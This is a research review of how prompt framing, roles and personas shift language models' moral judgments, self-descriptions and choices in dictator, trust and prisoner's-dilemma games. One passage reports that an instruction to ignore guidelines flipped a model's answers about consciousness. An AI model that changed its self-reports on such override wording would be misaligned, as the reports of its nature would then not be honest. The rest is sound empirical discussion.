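A different measure of the same thing gave the opposite result for a base model. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) calculated the probability that a small OLMo 2 model assigned to complete sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today", rather than asking it for ratings. A positive difference in average log probability means that the "I" version was more likely. Over ten sets of sentences, the difference was +0.15 in the base model, −0.36 after supervised fine-tuning (the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example dialogues), and about −0.2 after the later stages.

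The base model therefore favoured feelings in the first person, whereas the base models in Plisiecki and colleagues' study agreed with distress items more readily for a simulated human. But the measurements differ. "You" refers to whoever is being spoken to rather than to a typical human, and some of Šekrst's comparison sentences are about animals. A model can also assign a high probability to a sentence without endorsing it, since "I feel" may simply be a common way for people to write. Šekrst's result comes from ten sets of sentences and one model with a billion parameters, so it is a reason to be cautious about Plisiecki and colleagues' base-model finding but not enough to overturn it.

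Šekrst draws no conclusion about whether word frequency explains the reversal after fine-tuning, because she had only seven usable sets. First-person versions of the sentence openings were about five times as common as the others in the pre-training text but only about twice as common in the fine-tuning dialogues, which would fit that explanation. Among the individual sentences she could compare, however, those whose frequency changed most did not show the largest change in the model.

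Her other results show that the model's self-description depends heavily on the prompt's instructions and format. The finished model's answers to "Are you conscious?" denied consciousness in 23 of 25 runs, but claimed it in 19 of 25 when the prompt included an instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Removing the markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's reduced the share of texts written in the voice of an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. A self frame sent in the usual chat format may therefore be close to an assistant frame, whatever its wording.

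### An experiment to separate the explanations

The Assistant could produce the whistleblower result without any change of character, by giving its opinion, its forecast and its intention in answer to the three questions. This is consistent with the view that the model answers from one disposition under every frame, but also with the character view, because none of the prompts assigns a role. The questionnaire studies, with prompts about how "a typical human would answer", come closer to a change of character, but the Assistant can forecast that answer without playing anyone.

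Random sensitivity to wording is a poor explanation for the main gap. A difference of around 40 points in the same direction across six models is far larger than the 7.5% of verdicts that surface edits flipped in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, though that study used other dilemmas. The questionnaire scores were also stable under rewording, with an average correlation of 0.84 between scores for the same trait across three versions that had no sentences in common. Results for single items were much less stable. Plisiecki and colleagues measured how much more the models disagreed about an item under the neutral prompt than when simulating a human. These measurements correlated 0.54 with the original ones when the researchers repeated the same items, 0.39 when they paraphrased them and 0.11 when they wrote new items on the same theme. This instability could affect any experiment that relies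 on a single question such as "Do you report it?"

A more decisive experiment would put the person who answers into the story and add a participant frame. Suppose a model says in 95% of runs that reporting a best friend is right, and in 93% that it would report the friend itself. It also expects 40 of 100 nurses to report their best friend. The experimenter then tells it, "You are Maria, a nurse, and you see your best friend break into a house. Do you report it?"

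If the model answers as Maria, it should report in roughly 40% of runs, and this rate should change with her description. For example, it should be lower if she is described as having covered for her friend before. If the Assistant's disposition persists when the model plays Maria, the rate should stay near 93%, even though the model predicts that most nurses would keep quiet. If the difference between frames comes mostly from wording, the reporting rates for ten paraphrases of Maria's prompt should differ from one another about as much as they differ from the rate in the self frame.

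A real nurse filling in a questionnaire might claim to report more often than she does, so the experimenter should ask the model to predict both what 100 nurses would say and what they would do. Half the prompts should ask "Do you keep quiet?", so that a habit of answering Yes is not mistaken for a moral choice. Some stories should also reverse the usual pattern by making reporting common but wrong, such as one in which shop staff routinely report hungry children who take bread. In that story, a model whose own choice follows what it calls right should report less often than it expects the staff to.

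## Whether a model chooses differently as actor and as observer

The whistleblower prompts never place the model at the scene of the crime, so they cannot show whether a model chooses differently when it has to act. *ABHBench* tested this more directly by giving seven models the same dilemma in two ways, with the model either as the android that has to decide or as an outsider who states a preference.

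### An android with a gun

The dilemma comes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. An android is helping the police stop a wave of incidents in which other androids endanger people. It visits a robotics pioneer who alone has information that could prevent further harm. He hands the android a gun and says he will share the information only if it shoots his household android.

The actor prompt begins "You are an android, making decisions in a real situation" and tells the model to choose between shooting and not shooting. The observer prompt begins "An android is in a real situation" and asks which option the model prefers. The researchers also ran four versions with more context. Three added the game's dialogue, its screenshots or both, and the fourth replayed the decision from the full game chapter. The table gives the percentage of answers in favour of shooting, with the actor figure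 first and the observer figure second.

| Model | Text only | With dialogue | With images | With both | Full chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 38.1 → 91.5 | 6.8 → 23.7 | 26.3 → 77.1 | 4.2 → 8.5 | 0.0 → 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 28.8 → 16.1 | 19.9 → 13.6 | 27.4 → 25.4 | 53.1 → 5.9 | 16.9 → 11.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 57.6 → 63.6 | 13.5 → 22.9 | 41.1 → 24.6 | 38.8 → 2.5 | 39.0 → 91.5 |
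| GLM-4.5V | 77.1 → 24.6 | 27.1 → 94.1 | 13.6 → 3.4 | 30.5 → 44.1 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 → 2.5 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1 → 2.5 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| o3 | 87.3 → 50.0 | 64.2 → 22.0 | 40.2 → 9.3 | 17.5 → 6.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

In the text-only version, four of the seven models changed by 20 points or more. Gemma favoured shooting much more often as an observer, while GLM-4.5V, o3 and GPT-4o favoured it much less often. Averaged over all seven models, the rate fell only from 45% to 36%, because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the average change was 26 points.

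GPT-4o had the smallest of the four large changes, so it is a good one to check against chance. It favoured shooting in 27 of 118 runs as actor and 3 of 118 as observer. If the frame made no difference, one would expect the 30 answers to split evenly, 15 in each frame, with 103 answers against shooting in each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from these expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

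2 × 12²/15 + 2 × 12²/103 ≈ 22

A value above 3.84 occurs by chance one time in 20, and a value of 22 about three times in a million. With 35 comparisons, one or two would pass the usual threshold by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter one. Thirteen differences passed it, five of them increases in shooting and eight decreases.

In the full chapter, the shooting rates of six of the seven models differed by 6 points or less between actor and observer. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 never shot as actors in that version, so their rates could not fall. The two GPT models shot in fewer than 1% of runs in every version except the text-only one. The full chapter also includes notes on the story so far, which each model wrote while playing the android. The observer prompt kept those notes, changing only a few pronouns, so the observer was still working from the actor's account of events.

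### How much of this is perspective

The chi-square test accounts for variation between runs but not between wordings, and each frame had only one wording. With the 15-point spread between wordings from the earlier example, the standard error would be about 22 points, roughly as large as GPT-4o's change. The changes for Gemma and GLM-4.5V would still be more than twice the standard error.

Other tests in *ABHBench* suggest that details other than perspective can also change some of these models' choices considerably. In the version with dialogue, giving the characters new names reduced o3's shooting rate as actor from 64.2% to 48.3%, while making it an observer reduced the rate to 22.0%. For GPT-4.1, new names raised the rate from 0.6% to 13.6%, a bigger change than perspective produced in any version. The way images were presented had an even larger effect. With images and dialogue, Gemma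 shot 4.2% of the time when it saw 16 screenshots combined in one picture and 90.7% when it saw them one by one at full size. The larger images show more detail, but the frame and the story stayed the same.

The prompts also differ in that one tells the model to choose and the other asks what it prefers. Someone can prefer that an android shoot without being willing to pull the trigger themselves, or can enjoy the darker turn in a story. In the whistleblower study, changing only the closing question moved answers by about 40 points.

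The actor prompt also makes the model an android, like the victim. Models use this in their reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which took only the actor version, wrote that "as an android myself" it had to consider whether androids have moral standing. The observer prompt removes both the need to act and the kinship with the victim, so the results can't separate their effects.

All five versions use the same dilemma, and a different one could give a different pattern. For example, when GPT-4o played an android on a footbridge, it pushed a second android into the path of a trolley to save a human worker in every run, so an observer could hardly favour that choice more often. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, having been released between May 2024 and August 2025. *ABHBench* concludes that third-person results cannot stand in for first-person behaviour. That seems right for these models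 and this dilemma, but any of the differences between the prompts could have caused the gap in results.

### Taking one's own side in a dispute

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* used 131 everyday relationship disputes, chosen because human judges had disagreed about them. The model rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (strongly the narrator) to 5 (strongly the other party). Human ratings averaged 3, which is neutral. The researchers compared the model's ratings as an outsider with its ratings when told to imagine being the narrator or the other party, and averaged the scores over 100 personas.

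| Model | Outsider | As the narrator | As the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.30 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.71 | 3.83 | 2.28 |

As outsiders, both models blamed the narrator slightly more than the opponent. When they took the narrator's part, their average ratings rose above 3, which put most of the blame on the opponent. When they took the opponent's part, they blamed the narrator more heavily than they had as outsiders. The average ratings in the two roles differed by 1.48 points for GPT-4o and 1.55 for Llama, on a scale that spans only 4 points.

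The researchers had predicted this direction, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. The role effect is also mostly larger than the effect of option order. Reversing the options moved GPT-4o's score by 0.13 and Llama's by 0.34, though Llama's smallest role effect, 0.43 as the opponent, is not much larger than its order effect.

It is less clear that the models' judgment changed. "Imagine that you are the narrator" can mean "judge this as the narrator would", and people in quarrels usually think the other side is to blame. A model could correctly predict the narrator's view without changing its own opinion of the dispute. Each prompt also assigned a persona with traits such as age, country and political outlook, so even the "outsider" was playing a role. The study had no ratings from people who imagined themselves in each role, so it offers no human comparison.

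This pattern differs from the one in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewritten Reddit posts, where changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, mostly towards blaming both parties or neither. Those rewrites never gave the model a side, so it had no role to favour.

### Following an assigned moral outlook

Other experiments supply the values in the prompt and test how closely the model follows them when it answers as a character and when it answers about one. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) collects 345 high-stakes dilemmas from medicine, business, journalism and politics, each with descriptions of a "Character A" who has stated priorities. In one dilemma, someone could win clients by reporting fewer billable hours than they worked, against company policy. If Character A puts ethical standards first, the correct answer to whether A would find this acceptable is No.

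The third-person prompt asks for the answer "from Character A's perspective". The first-person prompt says "Suppose you are Character A" and asks whether the action is acceptable "to you". Models gave the correct answer significantly less often with the first-person prompt.

Lee and colleagues also measured steerability, which is how far a character description moves a model towards one value when that value conflicts with another. Suppose 0 means a model always sides with safety and 1 means it always sides with self-esteem. The model scores 0.4 with no character and 0.1 with a character who puts safety first. It has moved 0.3 of a possible 0.4, so its steerability towards safety is 75%.

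For most pairs of values, steerability was higher in the third person. One exception was steering towards safety over self-esteem, which worked better in the first person. The researchers suggest that training strongly emphasises safety, so a prompt addressed to "you" brings out a preference the model already has. This would fit the modest version of the single-disposition view, with more of the model's own values getting into the answer when it plays Character A than when it reports on A.

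The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the result, though, and a related finding is fragile. If a model's own values interfere with steering, a strong preference for one value should make the model harder to steer towards the opposite one. The researchers found a weak correlation in this direction among the most common pairs of values (−0.24), but it disappeared when they included all pairs (0.05).

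Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, found a similar effect of perspective on political opinions. They gave 12 models a moral questionnaire already filled in with answers that either endorsed or rejected a value, such as utilitarianism. The models then answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The researchers measured the shift as the distance between a model's position after seeing answers that endorsed the value and its position after seeing answers that rejected it.

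In the first-person version, the questionnaire contains the model's own answers, and the model gives its own opinions. In the third-person version, it contains someone else's answers, and the model predicts that person's opinions. In another version, the model plays a political strategist who picks the opinions most likely to attract a voter who gave those answers. The table shows the average shift across the 12 models.

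| Value | First person | Third person | Strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 3.67 | 5.37 | 6.08 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 3.07 | 2.60 | 4.56 |
| Care | 7.92 | 8.59 | 10.96 |
| Fairness | 8.62 | 8.65 | 11.65 |
| Loyalty | 6.16 | 7.28 | 9.04 |
| Authority | 7.61 | 8.55 | 10.15 |
| Purity | 5.52 | 5.99 | 7.39 |

The third-person effect was largest for utilitarianism. Endorsing utilitarianism instead of rejecting it moved one of the 12 models across the centre of the economic axis in the first person and six in the third person. Across all seven values, the average shift rose only from 6.1 in the first person to 6.7 in the third. The shift hardly changed for fairness, and the effect was reversed for deontology.

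The strategist version produced the largest shift for every value even though its prompt addresses the model as "you", so grammatical person can't be what enlarges the effect. The task is a more likely cause, because in the third-person and strategist versions the model works from another person's answers and has no reason to bring in its own opinions. GPT-4o rated how far the models' stated reasons drew on the assigned value, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings partly support this explanation. Third-person reasons scored higher than first-person reasons for five of the seven values, often by a small margin. For utilitarianism, the average was 3.3 in the first person and 4.3 in the third.

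A larger shift isn't necessarily a more accurate one. Yuan and colleagues also compared 30 human participants who leaned towards utilitarian answers with 30 who leaned against them. The two groups' average positions were about 2.0 apart, compared with about 3.1 for the models in the first person and 4.0 in the third. The models should differ more, because their questionnaires were entirely one-sided while the human groups only leaned one way. But the third-person prompt took the models further from the human figure, which could mean that they were exaggerating what a utilitarian believes.

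### Three ways of asking about a bad cake

The white-lie study, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, comes closest to changing only the grammatical person. The prompt gives the taster's true opinion of a cake as one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight phrases. People often use one of these, "not amazing", to be kind about a bad cake without quite lying.

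The third-person version calls for a prediction of what the taster "would be most likely to say", the first-person version for advice ("What should I say?"), and the second-person version for the model's own choice ("What would you say?"). Because the verb changes along with the pronoun, any difference in honesty between the versions could come from the kind of answer requested rather than from the pronoun.

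The researchers wanted to know how models weigh being informative against being kind, and averaged their estimates over the three versions. When they tested whether reasoning before answering makes models favour informativeness, their statistical model allowed each version its own baseline but assumed that reasoning had the same effect in all three. This suits their purpose, but it treats the frame only as something to control for, so the main results can't show whether a model is more honest as a taster or as an adviser. The data are public, and comparing the versions would be easy.

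### Whether any direction holds across models

Models do not shift their choices in a consistent direction between the actor and observer roles. Gemma was less willing to shoot as the actor, while o3 was more willing. The direction can also reverse within one model across versions of the prompt. In the text-only version, GLM-4.5V favoured shooting more as the actor (77.1%) than as an observer (24.6%), but adding dialogue reversed this (27.1% as the actor and 94.1% as an observer). The effect also reversed for Mistral Small 3.2 between the version with images and dialogue and the full chapter.

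Results are more consistent when the prompt gives models a role or a set of values. Both models in the dispute study sided with whichever party they played, and models usually followed an assigned outlook more closely as observers than as actors. The gun dilemma assigns no outlook and has no opponent to blame, so neither tendency predicts how models will respond to it.

On the character view, it isn't surprising that the direction differs between models, because each model has its own Assistant and its own idea of an android. The android might be loyal to its kind and refuse to shoot, or loyal to its mission and shoot. The models gave both kinds of reason. In further actor runs with images, the reasons were mostly about the mission or orders where shooting was common, and about empathy or morality where it was rare. But finding both directions gives the character view little support, because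 the view allows either. It also has to explain why some extra dialogue would reverse the difference between GLM-4.5V's android and its observer. The way models take sides in disputes is much better evidence for this view, because anyone could have predicted the direction from the role.

If a single disposition determines a model's choices under every frame, changing the frame should have little effect, so changes of 37 to 53 points in three models count against the strict version of this view. The near-zero rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the richer versions of the scenario look like a firm disposition not to shoot, but any view could explain a model that refuses in every frame. The modest version of the view better fits the results for assigned outlooks, whose effect in the first person seems to be weakened by the model's own values.

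If wording caused most of the differences between actor and observer, we would expect their direction to vary, and the reversals in GLM-4.5V and Mistral Small 3.2 fit that explanation best. Gemma and Mistral Small 3.1 fit it less well. As observers, Gemma favoured shooting more in all five versions and Mistral Small 3.1 favoured it less in all five. o3 also favoured it less as an observer in the four versions where it shot at all. If every direction were random, a given model would move the same way in all five versions at most one time in 16, and two or more of the seven models would do so at most about 7% of the time. Some models may therefore shift consistently in one direction, although most of the changes for Mistral Small 3.1 were small. The side taken in disputes is also harder to attribute to wording, because it followed the assigned role in both models.

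### Isolating grammatical person

To measure the effect of grammatical person, an experimenter has to vary it separately from the question. For the gun dilemma, this takes four prompts. Each says either "You are an android" or "An android is in a real situation", and ends with either an instruction to choose or a question about what the model prefers. In the table, the bold figures for o3 are real and the other two are invented.

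| | Choose an option | Say which you prefer |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an android" | **87%** | 60% |
| "An android is in a real situation" | 77% | **50%** |

With these numbers, changing the question would account for 27 of the 37 points between the two real figures, and changing the person for only 10. The existing data can't rule out this split or the reverse. Another prompt could tell the model that it is an android watching another android decide, which would separate the effect of kinship with the victim from the effect of having to act. Each prompt would need about ten paraphrases, and the set should include several dilemmas, some without androids.

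Disputes allow an even tighter comparison. The experimenter can describe a quarrel between Anna and Ben in the third person and always ask "Who is more to blame, Anna or Ben?" Only the opening sentence changes, to "You are Anna", "You are Ben" or "You know neither of them". Half the prompts in each group would also ask for the model's impartial opinion, whatever its role. If the model still favours Anna in those prompts when it is cast as Anna, the role has affected its judgment. If it no longer takes her side, it was probably acting the part and had the same view of the quarrel all along.

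## Giving money as an assistant, as a human participant and as an assigned personality

People give an average of 28% of the money in the dictator game, according to a 2011 meta-study by Christoph Engel. The average depends on who is playing and whether they are anonymous, and it tends to fall as the amount to be divided grows. Chat models that aren't assigned a role usually give about half. If a model can take on a human participant's choices as well as her name, telling it to play that participant should bring its gifts closer to what people give.

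### Gifts with no role and as an assistant

Einwiller and colleagues tried eight system prompts on each of eight models. One was empty, three were short, such as "You are an assistant", and four were long prompts from the commercial chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. Each pairing of a model with a prompt produced up to 100 usable answers. Most models tended to split the money evenly under every prompt, and when they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others.

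Replacing the empty prompt with "You are a helpful assistant" changed little, except in Mixtral. This comparison is the most direct test of the self and assistant frames for money. Every view would predict a small effect, because the Assistant speaks by default under both prompts.

The long prompts mattered more. DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B more generous. Grok's prompt did the same for all of these except DeepSeek, and Claude's had no significant effect. The paper also lists Llama among the models whose splits barely changed, so the effect on Llama is unclear. All four prompts set up an assistant, so a change of frame can't explain why their effects differ. Someone who holds the character view could reply that each prompt describes a slightly different assistant.

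Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to an even split when the wording, the sum or the unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 Mini were much more erratic, and Mixtral somewhat more. Gemini gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. An experimenter would therefore need to see a much larger framing effect in Gemini than in Claude before drawing a conclusion from it.

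Each model also converted its own free-text replies into amounts, and the researchers dropped refusals and invalid results. A prompt that made a model refuse more often could therefore have changed the average gift even if the amounts in the remaining replies stayed the same.

Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, also found that most models favour equal splits, and estimated how strongly the models dislike inequality. The estimate uses a standard formula for how much a player values an outcome:

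value = own money − α × (amount behind the other player) − β × (amount ahead)

A dictator with $10 who gives away g dollars, up to $5, ends up 10 − 2g dollars ahead of the recipient. The dictator values this outcome at 10 − g − β(10 − 2g), where β is the weight placed on being ahead. Each extra dollar given costs the dictator $1 and shrinks the lead by $2, so the dictator gives $5 if β is above one half and nothing if it is lower. If people behaved this way, an average gift of 28% would mean that 56% gave half and 44% gave nothing, but real people also give amounts in between.

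Cook and colleagues estimated that the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are in experiments. Hiding the social context made the models take more of the money, while personas had less effect. The even split may therefore depend on a model recognising that the task is about sharing with someone. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that a model may treat fairness as the safe answer, or may have no self-interest to weigh against it.

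### The model as a human participant

Economists were early to use language models in place of human experimental subjects. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), which John Horton later revised with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, called the simulated subject "homo silicus", after homo economicus, the calculating agent of economic theory. A researcher gives the model some money, information and preferences and observes what it chooses. Reruns of several classic experiments produced results qualitatively similar to the originals. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) applied the method to the dictator game, varying the personas and the framing of the experiment and comparing the gifts with human ones.

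Later work shows that a model given no further instructions can choose very differently from people. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) gave GPT-4o six dictator games from Charness and Rabin (2002). In each, the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions. In one game, for example, the dictator can keep 600 and give the other player 400, or keep 300 and give 700. People split fairly evenly between the options in five of the games and all made the same choice in the sixth, where one option was worse for both players. GPT-4o answered each game 1,000 times and strongly favoured the option called "Right" in nearly all the games. On average, the share of its answers choosing each option differed from the human share by 42 percentage points.

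Manning and Horton then replaced the single respondent with three personas. Each persona had scores from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and wanting the largest total payoff. They searched for the scores that best reproduced the human choices, which reduced the error to 0.20. One of the resulting personas was close to purely selfish, with 10 for self-interest and no more than 2 for the other traits. As a control, they ran the same search with scores for liking the television show *New Girl*, enthusiasm for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination of these brought the answers closer to people's, so the gain depended on the personas' attitudes to money.

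The tuned personas also did better in 20 games they had not been tuned on. For the player who picks the final division, GPT-4o's error was 0.29 without personas and 0.15 with them. Choosing between the options by coin toss would have given an average error of 0.26, based on the published human choices in 18 of the 20 games. GPT-4o therefore did slightly worse than a coin toss without personas and clearly better with them. In eight new three-player games with 494 human participants, tuning reduced the error by less, from 0.26 to 0.21.

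The researchers fitted this mixture of personas to human choices, and much of its success comes from the differences between the personas' choices. GPT-4o can evidently play several kinds of giver, but it did not produce this variety when asked without a persona.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) found a similar mismatch in smaller models. It tested 12 open models in several economic games, and none matched the human average gift of 28% in the dictator game. To match, a model's average gift had to be within 5 percentage points of the human average, with the 90% confidence interval of the difference entirely inside that margin. The test is strict, and failing it does not show whether a model gave too much or too little. All the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so frontier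 models might do better.

In a public-goods game, players contribute to a shared pot that grows and is then divided equally. Eight of 11 models matched people in the first round, but people contribute about half of their money in that round, so a model that answers "half" to any question about sharing would match them too. Qwen3 14B contributed exactly half in both the first and tenth rounds. People's contributions fall to about 15% by the tenth round, and none of the 11 models matched that.

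### Base models with life stories

In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) used base models instead. Like Kang and colleagues, they think post-training leaves a chat model with a single voice, and they argue that it also removes less attractive human traits. To create each simulated person, they had a base model answer interview questions about a person's life and kept the answers as a long first-person story. They then matched the stories to the demographics of real participants in earlier studies.

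Those studies had measured how much more Democrats and Republicans gave to members of their own party than to members of the other. The researchers compared the life stories with three shorter descriptions of the same demographic facts. The table shows how far the simulated gap in giving was from the human gap, averaged over three models, two studies of each game and both parties.

| How the prompt describes the person | Error in the dictator game | Error in the trust game |
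|---|---|---|
| Long life story | $0.13 | $0.21 |
| Questions and answers about demographics | $0.46 | $0.56 |
| Short biography ("I am a Republican") | $0.56 | $0.50 |
| Short description ("You are a Republican") | $0.52 | $0.45 |

The human gaps in these studies ranged from $0.65 to $2.46, so the simulations based on shorter descriptions were often badly wrong. This is good evidence that detail about a person improves a simulation of how that person treats others. It is weaker evidence about post-training, because the studies did not use the games to compare base models with chat models given the same life stories.

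A simulation can also get the gap between gifts to each party right while getting the amounts wrong. In the simulation of a 2014 study, Democrats gave $4.56 to other Democrats and $3.70 to Republicans, while the human participants gave $3.82 and $3.14. Simulated Republicans also gave too much to both parties. In the simulation of a 2019 study, the errors were mostly smaller, and most of the gifts were too low.

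Moon and colleagues also used the simulation to ask why the gap among human participants was so much larger in 2019 ($2.40 on average) than in the earlier study ($0.67). They swapped the two studies' instructions, dates and pools of participants. The 2019 instructions increased the simulated gap by $1.18 on average, the later date by $0.40, and the different participants by almost nothing. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold type, of the other player's party. Such sensitivity to instructions is not always a fault, because real participants may well have reacted to the reminder too, and a simulation that ignored it would then be less accurate.

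### One adjective, and the features behind it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested two personalities that differed by one word. They told Llama 3.1 8B that it was either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and asked how much of $100 it would give to an anonymous recipient. A neutral prompt assigned no personality. They calculated the average gift from the probabilities of the valid amounts among the ten most likely next tokens, rather than from sampled answers.

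| Prompt | Average gift |
|---|---|
| Generous | 49.1% |
| Neutral | 46.4% |
| Selfish | 22.1% |
| People (Engel's meta-study) | 28% |

Assigning a "generous" personality raised the gift by less than 3 points, while assigning a "selfish" one lowered it by 24, so the default was already close to the generous personality. The selfish personality gave only about 6 points less than the average person. People whom others would call selfish presumably give less than that, so the selfish personality was probably too generous, as the modest version of the single-disposition view predicts. But "selfish" is also close to an instruction to keep the money, which a model could follow without adopting a personality.

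The researchers then looked for the internal activity that produced the difference. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. People can often say what a feature responds to. The search proceeded in steps:

- They subtracted the network's activity under the selfish prompt from its activity under the generous one, and scored each feature by how closely it lined up with the difference.
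- They repeated this for eight other pairs of prompts, with different sums, tasks and adjectives (such as "prosocial" and "egoistic"), and discarded features that dropped out or changed direction.
- They kept the 2,048 highest-scoring features, about 0.02% of the total.
- They sorted these by whether they were more active on tasks with several reasoning steps, such as school mathematics, or on tasks about quick associations, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence.

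Zhang and colleagues tested whether the features that differ between the prompts affect the gift. They ran the generous prompt but set some features to the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the 328 features linked to reasoning reduced the average gift by 10.3 points, more than a third of the 27-point difference between the two personalities. Changing a similar number linked to quick associations reduced it by 1.0 point, and changing the same number of unclassified features reduced it by 0.6. The reverse swap raised gifts under the selfish prompt.

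They also turned the differences into a single direction and added it to the network's activity under the neutral prompt. Adding it moved gifts towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The direction also worked in games that had not been used to find it. As the investor in a trust game, where the money sent grows and the other player may return some, the model normally sent 16.4% of its money. This rose to 43.2% with the direction added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted. Answers to three numerical riddles barely changed, so the direction did not simply make the model produce larger or smaller numbers.

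This is strong evidence that one adjustable mechanism in this model affects giving across games. It does not show that the model contains separate generous and selfish givers, because a single giver with adjustable generosity would produce the same results. The evidence also comes from one small model, which answered without reasoning first.

People send about half of their money in trust games, according to the meta-analysis behind Bin Tareaf's benchmark, and give away 28% in dictator games. Llama instead gave away more in the dictator game (46.4%), where nothing could come back, than it sent in the trust game (16.4%), where something could. General generosity would not produce this pattern, but a habit of splitting things equally might, because only the dictator game looks like a problem of dividing a sum.

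### Personalities in games of cooperation

Several studies use the prisoner's dilemma or a variant of it to test cooperation. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote 20 characters, such as Pedro, who is charming but focused on profit, and Catarina, who values keeping her word above all else. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini, which had a fixed prompt.

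Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while the two "analytical" characters exploited the other player more often. Yet Phi-4 and Ministral 3B cooperated in nearly every session, whichever character they played. This may reflect a disposition that persists in every role, but cooperating in a repeated game also makes sense for a selfish character. If both sides cooperate throughout, each earns 45 points. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round, but only 19 in total if the other side defects in the remaining 14. A profit-focused character like Pedro could cooperate for this reason, so the dictator game is a better test of his character.

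Bin Tareaf's benchmark included a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, which had both cooperated in every round without it. But asking Qwen3 8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points, about as much as the persona did. Listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 points, although this gave the model no new information.

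Such effects of layout were less common than effects of content. Across three of the games, changing what the prompt told the models, or how the models ran, produced a significant shift in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in 8 of 71. These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest sceptical view, that assigning a personality is no different from any other edit. Still, an experimenter who tests a selfish persona on one model, with the actions listed in only one order, could easily mistake an effect of layout for an effect of personality.

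### Whether role-players act on what they say about people

A model playing a participant may just be predicting what such a person would do. If so, its predictions about a group of people should match the choices it makes when playing members of that group. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, using a trust game with Gemma 2 27B and two Llama 3.1 models. The sender has $10, and the receiver gets triple the amount sent and can return some of it.

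The researchers asked each model how attributes such as age, education or openness to experience affect trust. The model then played 50 different senders, and the researchers compared the order it had predicted (for example, which age group would send most) with the order of the amounts it sent. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When the question did not mention the game, the median correlation over nine attributes was between 0.49 and 0.80. When the question described the game's rules, agreement did not improve, and the medians were between 0.40 and 0.50.

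These figures probably understate the agreement. With only 50 senders, the order of the groups is mostly chance for any attribute that hardly affects the amounts. Some attributes also have very few levels. Citizenship has only two, so its correlation has to be 1 or −1. For openness, all three models predicted the right order under every way of asking. They were less accurate about the size of the effects. When asked for dollar amounts, they predicted that openness would explain far more of the variation than it did.

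Including a model's own predictions in the role-play prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When the researchers supplied slightly altered predictions, to see whether they could impose a different belief, the correlation between the supplied belief and the amounts sent was 0.30 for the larger Llama, 0.08 for Gemma and −0.14 for the smaller Llama. A model that simply followed the supplied belief would have had a higher correlation. However, the smaller Llama's correlation rose to 0.40 when the predictions were heavily altered. There is no obvious reason for this, which suggests the results are very noisy.

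In a separate test, the models predicted their own transfers as a given character over six rounds, against a receiver who always returned the same amount. For most combinations of model and receiver, predictions were less accurate for later rounds. Mannekote and colleagues used older models that answered without extended reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning models may be more consistent. For the models they tested, a participant's choice was related to the model's prediction about such people, but the two were not interchangeable.

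### What would count as a different giver

No study appears to have given the same model the same sum of money under the self, assistant and participant frames. Einwiller and colleagues cover only the self and assistant frames. The cake story in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* has a similar format, with a third-person version and versions meant to represent a model's use as an assistant and as an agent. But the story is about tact, and no version includes an instruction to be a human volunteer.

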